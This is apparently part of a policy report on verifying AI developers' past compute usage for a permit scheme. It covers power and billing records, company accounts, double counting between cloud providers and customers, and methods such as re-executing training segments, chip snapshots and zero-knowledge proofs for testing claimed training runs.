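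The auditor also needs to know whether the 100 MW covers the whole facility or only the computing equipment. Data centres also use power for cooling and lose some in distribution, and Epoch AI assumes that the whole facility draws between 1.1 and 1.7 times as much as the computing equipment. If 100 MW is the figure for the whole facility, the estimate falls to between 5 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could therefore inflate its claim considerably by reporting the facility's total power as that of the computing equipment.

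Electricity bills are better evidence of usage than a site's capacity is, because a new data centre may take months to fill. But bills need careful reading, because power use does not rise in proportion to work. Suppose a site draws 30 MW when its chips are idle and 100 MW when all are busy (both figures are invented). If its bills show an average of 79 MW, the chips were busy 70 percent of the time, because the site used 49 of the 70 MW between idle and full power. Dividing 79 by 100 would overstate this as 79 percent.

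Satellite images can help date an expansion. SpaceX reported 1 gigawatt of capacity for March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated, using a model based on satellite images, that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January. Neither images nor electricity meters show which company used a chip, so at a shared site auditors can use them only to check the tenants' combined claims.

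### Company accounts

A company's accounts show what it paid for compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. An auditor who assigned spending to the wrong quarter would therefore make a large error.

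Converting dollars into compute requires a price. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-equivalent chip-hour in 2024. The company reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute that year, which would have bought between 1.0 billion and 1.7 billion chip-hours. A developer that bought 1.0 billion could therefore overstate its usage by more than half without contradicting its accounts.

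Published accounts also combine figures that a regulator would want to separate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year total went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't explain in the filing how it divides its shared compute between these uses and serving customers, nor does it give the mix of chips or their power in gigawatts. SpaceX's accounts combine cloud computing with other infrastructure, and its AI division includes the social network X.

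A supplier's accounts can show more about a company's compute use than the company's own accounts do. In 2025, CoreWeave announced a contract with Meta worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion and reported that only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10 percent of it. Meta therefore paid at most about $200 million that quarter, which Epoch AI calculates is no more than a third of the contract's full rate. If Meta claimed usage as if the whole contract were already running, CoreWeave's filing would contradict the claim.

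A company's stock market filings from before it expected permits are probably more reliable than its other public statements, because it could face penalties for misleading investors.

### Epoch AI's estimates for five developers

Epoch AI combined many of these records to estimate how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI had available for research, training and inference. It published the estimates in September 2026.

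The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it 90 percent likely that this figure covers computing equipment alone, and allows for 50 megawatts of rounding in either direction. To convert power into chips, it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. A longer delay means that OpenAI had fewer of the newest chips and so less compute per megawatt.

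Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. It assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, then repeatedly draws a random value for each one and calculates the result. For OpenAI, the median result was the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and 90 percent of the results were between 1.25 and 2.19 million.

The other estimates use different evidence. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, it estimates how many working chips each parent company owns and what share its laboratory gets, and for Meta it adds a small amount of rented compute. SpaceXAI's figure comes mostly from chip counts at its two main sites.

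| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 1,250,000–2,190,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 1,010,000–2,550,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,720,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,640,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

All figures are in H100-equivalents. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips internally. Epoch AI thinks Meta's laboratory had between 33 and 80 percent of the company's working chips, and calls this range "vibe-sy".

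As a check, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending. This gave 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the main estimate. It gave 506,000 for the end of 2024, about a third more than the estimate based on power.

Epoch AI's separate dataset, *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), tracks "ownership, not usage", so it attributes rented chips to the cloud company. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, while Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. A regulator that mistook ownership for usage would credit Google with about three times Google DeepMind's usage, and OpenAI and Anthropic with almost no usage.

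### Which overclaims an estimate can expose

Suppose that OpenAI really had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it claimed 3.5 million, that would be far outside the interval and the regulator would investigate. If it claimed 2 million, an exaggeration of 15 percent, that would be inside the interval and look normal. It would have to exaggerate by more than 26 percent to exceed the upper end.

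But the true number could be near the lower end of the interval. If OpenAI had only 1.3 million, it could claim 2.1 million, over 60 percent too much, and stay within the interval. The top of Google DeepMind's interval is 2.5 times the bottom, so the estimate does even less to limit overclaiming there. SpaceXAI's interval is narrower, with a top only 1.34 times the bottom.

A claim outside the interval does not prove fraud, because even if the intervals are accurate, an honest developer has a 5 percent chance of being above the upper end. With five honest developers and independent errors, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will be. In practice, some errors are shared. If Epoch AI overestimated every developer's compute per megawatt by 20 percent, all the totals would be too high, but each developer's share would be unaffected. The estimates may therefore be somewhat better for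 comparing developers than for measuring any one of them, and shares determine how a fixed cap is divided.

The estimates are also for a single date, whereas a permit claim covers a period. OpenAI had about 7.9 billion chip-hours available in 2025 if its compute grew at a constant percentage rate during the year, or 9.3 billion (18 percent more) if it grew in a straight line. The estimates count all available chips, including idle ones, because Epoch AI doesn't model utilization.

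The evidence is also not fully independent of the companies. The OpenAI estimate uses OpenAI's own number, and the Anthropic estimate uses a competitor's number, which Epoch AI treats as possibly biased. If permits depended on such estimates, developers would have a reason to publish high figures for themselves and leak low ones for their rivals.

### When a provider and its customer claim the same hours

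In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, or roughly 2.5 billion chip-hours a year. Both companies could support a claim to those same hours with genuine documents, SpaceX with its chip purchase records and electricity bills and Anthropic with its invoices.

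To prevent double counting, the regulator needs matching records from the provider and the customer, and a rule that credits each hour to only one company. The provider lists the customer, chip type, site, dates and hours for each rental, and the customer submits the same details from its own books. Suppose a provider's meters show 10 million chip-hours, with 6 million going to a laboratory, 3 million to a reseller and 1 million to the provider's own researchers. The provider claims all 10 million, the laboratory claims 7 million, and a start-up that rented from the reseller claims 3 million, for a total of 20 million. If the rule credits whoever decided what to run, the laboratory gets 6 million and the provider gets 1 million. The start-up gets 3 million, provided that the reseller's invoices confirm its claim.

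Resellers are common enough to affect these checks. Microsoft, for example, obtains some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. The smaller cloud company, Microsoft and the customer can then all hold genuine invoices or meter readings for the same chips.

Matching also requires the regulator to know which company is behind each account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that cloud providers verify their largest customers much as banks do. Providers would identify each customer's owners, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer re-rented it to. The stated purpose would be hard to verify. The proposal targets dangerous AI development, not permits, but the same checks would help reveal a company that claimed the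 same rental twice through two subsidiaries.

Such rules would be of limited use for past years, when providers had less reason to check. Customers can falsify many of the details that identify them, so the regulator might have to trace old payments through bank records. Reporting duties also need enforcement. American banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

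Matching records doesn't determine who should get credit for the usage when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude, and counts all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and booked only 20 percent of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, and estimates that this choice could change the companies' totals by 10 to 25 percent. A permit regulator should apply one rule to both companies. It could credit whoever paid for the chips, or whoever could have moved them to other work. Crediting whoever could have moved the chips fits the purpose of permits better, but Epoch AI notes that developers may not be able to move chips in a partner's cloud. In that case the cloud company would get the credit, even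 for compute that Anthropic had paid for.

### Linked companies and in-house data centres

Two matching records are good evidence only if the companies did not agree on a false figure. Most providers would gain nothing by inflating a customer's usage, but a provider that has invested in the customer gains if extra permits make the customer more valuable. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Heim and colleagues warn that developers and providers with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their warning is about reports that hide compute, but it also applies to reports that inflate it.

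Linked companies would still have to make their other records agree. If a provider added 50 million chip-hours to its invoices at $2 an hour, it would need to show $100 million of extra revenue and enough spare chips at a particular site. The customer could pay and get the money back through another contract, so the auditor should examine all large payments between the two companies. A provider with many idle chips could attribute the false hours to them, and only utilization or power data would show that the chips had done no work.

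A developer that uses its own data centres has no outside provider. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI get most of their compute from their parent companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. For in-house compute, an auditor has to rely more on chip deliveries, electricity bills and charges between departments. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. An inspector can count today's chips but cannot see how the company divided them in an earlier year.

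### Limits of privacy and trade secrecy

Cloud providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data, and some offer services that make it technically impossible. They can therefore confirm how long a customer had a cluster, but not what it ran. If a scheme counted only training, the provider could check whether the pattern of use was plausible for training, but the developer would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

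The regulator should collect the records itself instead of asking providers to compare them. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict competing providers from exchanging information about customers. Five companies own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so a few providers hold most of the relevant records. Records on foreign customers would be harder to collect, because European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's country if it is an ally. The permit regulator would then depend on that government to pass on the totals.

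Developers will also want to keep their figures from competitors. Anthropic blacked out the total of its future compute commitments in its public prospectus. A permit law could require developers to submit full figures in confidence, but rivals could then not help find false claims the way they can in the American refrigerant scheme. Publishing only each company's total for a past year would be a reasonable compromise. Monthly figures might reveal when a developer trained a particular model and how large the run was. An old yearly total would reveal much less, and outsiders could still compare the claim with their own estimates.

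## Testing the records of past training runs

Invoices and power data show how much compute a developer could have used, but not which training runs it carried out. To test whether a run took place, an auditor can ask for its training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings, random seeds and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) that let someone repeat the run. A genuine transcript also shows how many tokens the model processed, so the auditor can calculate the run's compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

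### Repeating part of a run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every training run in full would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. Re-execution is cheaper because the auditor repeats only a random sample of segments, where a segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. For each sampled segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, runs the recorded data through the recorded code in the recorded order, and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint at the end.

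The two sets of weights rarely match exactly, because small differences in how chips order and round their calculations build up over many steps. The auditor therefore has to allow some error. Choi and colleagues treat the weights as a point in space and calculate

error = distance between the repeated and recorded end points / average distance moved,

where the average covers the movement in the recorded segment and in the repeated one. Suppose the weights moved 10 units in both, and the end points are 0.5 apart. The error is 5 percent, which could easily be noise. If the developer had trained on much less data than it recorded, the end points might be 8 apart, and the auditor would reject the segment. (These distances are invented.)

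The auditor also needs chips that can run the old code. If the original hardware was rare or very expensive, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor then repeats only a few of the shorter pieces between those checkpoints.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false. One random check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

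1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 30% | 9 |

If 59 checks all pass, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the segments are false.

These checks can expose exaggerations too small to show up in outside records. Suppose a developer used 100 units and claims 115. If it has to support the whole claim with transcripts, 15 of every 115 segments must be false, and 22 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

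The auditor should draw segments from all of a developer's claimed runs, in proportion to each run's compute. If a developer claims 20 runs of equal compute and one never happened, 59 checks spread across all 20 would probably find the false one. Doing all 59 checks on a single run would leave the other 19 untested.

The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run, but each check takes more compute if the developer saved checkpoints less often. If Meta had kept 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints (an invented number) from the 30.84 million H100-hours it used to train Llama 3.1 405B, 59 checks would take about 1.8 million H100-hours, or $3.6 million at $2 an hour. With 10,000 checkpoints, they would take a tenth of that. But the weights of a model this size fill about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would need 8.1 petabytes of storage. To restart training properly, the developer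 must usually also save the optimizer state, the running averages that help set the size of each update.

Sampling saves little work when a run has few checkpoints. If a run has only 100 segments and 5 are false, the auditor must repeat 45 segments, almost half the run, to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. The auditor would need 59 checks if the same segment could be drawn twice.

The formula assumes that every false segment fails when the auditor checks it. *SciCheck* (2026) tested this on small models by making 10 checks on each partly fabricated run. According to the formula, at most 35 percent of runs with a tenth of their segments fabricated should pass, and at most 3 percent of runs with three tenths fabricated. The measured rates were 31 to 49 percent and 2 to 4 percent. The worst result came mostly from unlucky draws. For one model, all 10 checks missed the fabricated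 segments in 47 percent of runs, when the exact probability was 30 percent. The comparison worked well on completely fabricated segments. But honest repeats can be so noisy that the permitted error has to be large, up to 0.84 in *SciCheck*, and a partly false segment might then pass.

The developer must hand over the transcript, or at least a cryptographic fingerprint of it, before learning which segments the auditor will check. The auditor can add targeted checks to the random ones. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking fine-tuning done by an outside contractor, sorts training steps into groups by measurements recorded at the time and draws at random from each group, so the sample is less likely to miss a small group of unusual steps.

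### Snapshots taken by the chips

Re-execution for this purpose grew out of proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model. Researchers soon showed that the proofs in early schemes of this kind could be forged.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to tie transcripts to physical chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the work and saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. It also stores a fingerprint of the copy where the developer cannot change it. An inspector later picks chips at random and reads their fingerprints, and the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the same weights. To keep the data and weights secret, the test runs on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first hands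 over only fingerprints of its files, then loads the files into the cluster.

The same sampling formula gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s does a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. At full speed, the run needs 3.8 percent of the chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95 percent chance that a chip in the run takes at least one during the run. Inspecting one random chip therefore has about a 3.6 percent chance of finding evidence of the run, and inspecting 63 has a 90 percent chance. Shavit estimates that monitoring such a developer for a year would take 771 inspections in total.

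Shavit aimed to catch developers hiding forbidden runs. In a permit audit, an inspector would instead use the snapshots to confirm that a claimed run had taken place. A chip that worked on a run for 90 days should have about nine snapshots that match successive points in the transcript. If the inspector found none, the chip almost certainly had not done the work.

Shavit did not test the proposed design in an experiment. It assumes that chips have security features that many chips sold by 2023 lacked, and that inspectors would notice physical tampering. It also leaves open how to reliably tell a true transcript from a false one. Chips cannot take snapshots of a run that has already finished.

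### Testing what a model remembers

Choi and colleagues looked for tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment. They found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this by subtracting the model's prediction error on a given passage from its average error on text it has never seen. The difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, then slowly shrinks. An auditor who has the data and its claimed order can look for these jumps without repeating any training.

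The same test can expose a developer that claims to have trained on more data than it did. The auditor finds the jump size that 10 percent of unseen passages fall below. If the model trained on all the claimed passages, far fewer than 10 percent of them should fall below that size. If 4 percent do, the developer could have skipped up to about 40 percent of the data in that segment, since 4 is 40 percent of 10. This is an upper limit because some passages leave a weak trace even when the model has trained on them. To find out whether the developer skipped data, the auditor would repeat that segment of the training.

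To test the method, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated developers that skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data in a segment. The test used 1 percent of the training data and consistently told honest segments from false ones, even when the developer had skipped little of the data. They saw the same memory effect in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes of up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

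These tests use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original run. That figure doesn't include rerunning segments that look suspicious, so a full audit would use more.

Before training, the developer must also calculate the random seed from a fingerprint of the entire dataset. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to find a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. This does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics rather than proofs and expect others to find new ways around them.

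### A fingerprint at every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, want the developer to do most of the checking during training. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer state and the data at every weight update. It also repeats about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that the results match the record. Each entry in the record includes a code that depends on the previous entry, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain of codes. Outsiders can then check the record with much less computation than repeating the run would take.

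Because the software repeats 1 percent of the updates, its chance of catching a false record depends on how many updates are false. If 299 are false, it has a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. In a run of a million updates, 299 is only 0.03 percent, and an auditor who made 59 checks afterwards would probably miss them all.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It detected added, removed and replaced data almost every time, in amounts that other researchers consider enough to corrupt a model. With the system, training a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. It is unknown whether the increases in time and memory would stay that small on thousands of chips.

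The system depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the small program that signs the record, which runs on the developer's own machine. Assuming this may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, which Liu and Sharma also built, but permits worth millions of dollars would give a developer far more reason to tamper with it. The verifier also needs the exact weights and optimizer state from the start of training. A developer that did not use the software during a past run could produce this record only by repeating the run.

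### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation without revealing its data or weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the data and weights without disclosing them. It then rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

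Producing the proof is much harder. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, and later researchers have extended the technique to parts of larger models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof is slow partly because it has to cover every intermediate value and uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic.

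If the same factor of 1,000 applied to pretraining, proving all of Llama 3.1 405B's training would take about 31 billion H100-hours, more than three times what OpenAI had available in all of 2025. The developer could instead prove a random sample of steps. Proving 59 of the fine-tuning steps, at about four minutes each, would take about four hours. But a pretraining step for a frontier model is far larger, and the developer would need commitments to every step to show that it had not chosen which ones to prove.

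*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations for a 512-token test took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show how much compute went into training, so it would not help an auditor check a usage claim. It could help allocate capability rights, since a developer could prove an old model's score without revealing its weights. The developer would still need other evidence that the model existed before the cut-off date.

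*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design for full pretraining. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design before training, then publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. The auditor's device would record the traffic between machines, so the developer could not invent a consistent record of "phantom computations". The auditor would later ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps.

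Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the developer's training costs and that they could have a working version in about three years. These estimates still need testing, especially because earlier research put the overhead of zero-knowledge training proofs at around 500,000 times. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or sparse models, including several of the recent models described above. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs only as a tentative backup to repeating computations in an isolated facility.

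### Which past runs an auditor can still test

All these tests of training depend on records from the time of the run. Even zero-knowledge proofs do, because existing methods start from the training data and a random seed (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*). Some records cannot be made later. For example, a fingerprint that a developer publishes in 2028 cannot show that a file existed in 2025. A regulator can require good records for future runs, but grandfathering depends on usage in years when most developers had no reason to keep them.

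Past runs fall roughly into three groups.

| Surviving records | What an auditor can do | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Code, seeds, ordered data and closely spaced checkpoints | Repeat random segments | The recorded training leads to the recorded weights |
| Some checkpoints, data or logs | Look for contradictions | The claim is plausible |
| Only the final weights, or nothing | Compare the claim with outside records | The developer had enough compute |

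An auditor could repeat the Pythia training run, for example, because the research group EleutherAI published its checkpoints and the exact order of its training data. Commercial developers also save checkpoints during large runs in case of a crash, but they have less reason to keep them for years. Even with complete files, the auditor would have to get old software working on suitable chips.

A successful repeat shows that the recorded steps produce the recorded weights, but a different record might produce them too if the developer did not fix its seeds as Choi and colleagues recommend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that an inspector who tracks all of a developer's compute can at least limit how much is available for constructing a false record. That limit helps little with an old run, because the developer has since had years of further computing in which to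 construct one.

The second group would usually also include runs with monthly checkpoints, because repeating one segment would take a month on a cluster of the original size. For runs in this group, the auditor can check whether the weights change smoothly between checkpoints and whether the model's errors on unseen text generally fall. If the data and its approximate order survive, the memory test may also work. Passing these checks makes a claim more believable but doesn't prove that the run used that much compute.

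The third group includes reinforcement learning runs for which only the final weights remain and most experiments whose files the developer deleted. If the developer kept the rollouts it trained on, an auditor could count their tokens and perhaps repeat some updates, but would still know nothing about the rollouts the developer discarded.

Under the low-end rule for incomplete records, a developer would get full credit for a run that passed re-execution and had solid evidence of its date and ownership. For runs in the other groups, it would get credit only for the minimum compute that its remaining records and outside evidence established.

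### What a genuine transcript leaves unproved

Re-execution can show that a calculation is correct, but not when it took place. Old runs also become faster to repeat as a developer adds compute. If the developer's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has done recently, a run that took 90 days on all its chips would take about 8 days two years later. The developer could do the run after the baseline period and claim it as past usage. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of the date, such as the public release of the model, a fingerprint published at the time, or a cloud provider's invoice.

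A transcript also doesn't show who did the run. Anyone can download Pythia's checkpoints and data, and two companies that worked together may hold identical files. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the related point that checks on reinforcement learning records can show that nobody altered a stored record and that its steps are repeatable, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. To establish who did a run, the auditor has to match it to particular chips or rental contracts.

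If permits depend on chip-hours, the auditor would also need logs from the cluster, because the transcript shows which operations the run required but not how quickly the original chips did them. A perfect transcript of Apertus's training would fit both the 6 million chip-hours of the main run and the 8.8 million that include overheads.

Unrecorded experiments probably leave the largest gap in the audit. Even if an auditor could repeat every final training run OpenAI did in 2024, about 90 percent of the company's spending on research compute that year would remain untested. OpenAI may have kept some records of its larger experiments, but it probably started many small jobs that nobody expected to need again.

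*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator proves what every job did and shows that the jobs add up to its total capacity. This would rule out hidden work. If past records are incomplete, the same method gives only an upper limit on the compute used for experiments. Suppose a developer had 100 million chip-hours available, and the auditor has confirmed 10 million for final runs and 50 million for serving users. The developer could have used the other 40 million for experiments, or the chips could have been idle for most of that time. Power records might narrow the range, but they would not show which experiments the developer ran.

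A regulator could avoid the problem by crediting only runs that an auditor can repeat. Most of these would be final runs, so the rule would favour companies such as MiniMax that spend a smaller share of their research compute on experiments.

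## Keeping auditable records from now on

Auditors can repeat few past training runs, because most developers had no reason to keep the necessary records. Developers could keep better records of their current work, which a regulator could use if it later adopted permits. But while no permit scheme exists, developers get no permits for keeping records, so they need another reason to do it. The AI Futures Project proposed one in November 2026, suggesting that a company could use audited records to prove that it was slowing down.

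Lifland calls the records verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. Each company would regularly report how it divides its compute, for example between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and an outside auditor would check the report. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs such checks. For example, a regulator that required approval for large training runs would have to know that no company was doing them on unmonitored chips. He also warns that delaying only the training runs would create a "software overhang", in which companies keep improving their methods and progress jumps once the runs resume. Preventing this requires measuring and limiting research compute. Lifland rates his confidence in these arguments as medium.

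Larsen and Dean turn the idea into a procedure and add their 15 percent limit on capabilities research. They think this might gain a year, which is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up a more lasting regime. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests a conditional version, in which companies would have incentives to move resources out of automated AI research only if that research crossed a risk threshold. A permit regulator could use the same kind of records under either plan.

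### What each company logs

Larsen and Dean want every company to keep a database that accounts for all the compute it uses. Each entry covers one job and gives the chip type, the time window and the chip-hours. The other details depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | User | What it ran | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
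| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens, usually the text | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Staff member's or program's key | Model, number of tokens, usually the text | Research jobs it launched, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner | Model, number of tokens, usually the text | Jobs it monitored |

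One sample entry describes a research job that ran a training script on a collection of web data for 96,000 chip-hours on GB200s. Records link related jobs because an AI agent can start a job that starts several others. Without these links, an auditor might count the same hours under two jobs, or find nobody who could explain what a job was for.

When a customer's contract says the company keeps none of their text, the company logs only the number of tokens, which is enough for a permit audit. Suppose an entry lists 2 billion tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters and 1,000 H100-hours (all invented). At two operations per parameter for each token, the job took 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which means the chips ran at 11 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. If the entry listed only 100 chip-hours, that figure would be 112 percent, and at least one of the numbers would be wrong.

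A permit auditor would need several details that Larsen and Dean's table omits. Chip serial numbers and sites would show whether two companies had claimed the same hours. The auditor could convert hours into operations using the number format and the token counts for both training and inference jobs. For large training runs, the company should also keep the full training transcript.

### How the company classifies its jobs

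The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its compute was idle. Idle compute includes spare chips kept to replace broken ones, chips that are down, and new racks that have not started work.

Next, AI classifiers and staff decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes AI systems more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Experiments with new algorithms, data generation and filtering, and the training of stronger models all count, as does the internal inference that supports them. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases. Their sample result looks like this:

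| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They add the 2 percent to the company's capabilities total, which makes 66 percent.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid most of this classification. A company would set aside a minimum share of its compute for safety research and publish the results and nearly all the code. If it did capabilities research with that compute, it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published its work. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities research. But safety researchers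 might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best code, because they would then have to publish that code.

A permit regulator could ignore most of these categories if the cap covered all compute, and check only whether the chips were working or idle. It would need different categories for a cap on training. Larsen and Dean, for example, count the rollouts in reinforcement learning as internal inference, while a regulator would probably count them as training. Companies should therefore label each job in enough detail that someone could re-sort the jobs under another rule.

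### What the company publishes and the auditor checks

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would report how the company divided its compute, explain its methods and its conversion rates between chips, estimate the error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were really used for capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If only 1 percent were, the chance would be 26 percent for one disclosure but over 99.9 percent across a year's 26 disclosures. Somebody would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

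The disclosure would first appear in the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53. Larsen and Dean want to move it as soon as possible somewhere false statements carry real liability, such as a company's financial reports. They think executives would then check their staff's figures more carefully. They still see a risk that executives will lie, or that employees will conspire without the executives' knowledge. Figures could also drift in the company's favor without anyone intending to deceive.

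According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the company used its visible compute as it says and that it has no hidden compute. Hidden compute matters little while companies are building up a usage history, but becomes a serious danger once they have to surrender permits. An auditor who had counted a company's chips in the earlier years would then know roughly how much compute to expect.

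The sample disclosure gives percentages, but a permit regulator needs totals. The company could give the totals to the auditor in confidence and publish only a yearly figure. Lifland thinks publication is desirable but less essential than the audit.

### Whether an error of 6 percent is small enough

Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure to cheat. The 6 percent figure is an estimate for a proposed procedure, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of their plan.

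If the same accuracy applied to total usage, two companies that each used 100 units could report 106 and 94, and they would receive 53 and 47 percent of the permits. With the European Commission's 30 percent margin, the split could be 65 to 35. The baseline year also matters far more than a 6 percent error. In the earlier example, moving the baseline from the second year to the third halved company A's permits.

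The remaining error could still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a company accounts for 30 percent of the industry's usage history and receives 5 billion permits a year, each good for one chip-hour and worth $0.50 (all invented figures). If it overstated its usage by 6 percent, it would receive about 206 million more permits, worth $103 million a year. Random errors of 6 percent in each fortnightly report would matter less, because over 26 reports they would mostly cancel out and leave the yearly total off by about 1.2 percent.

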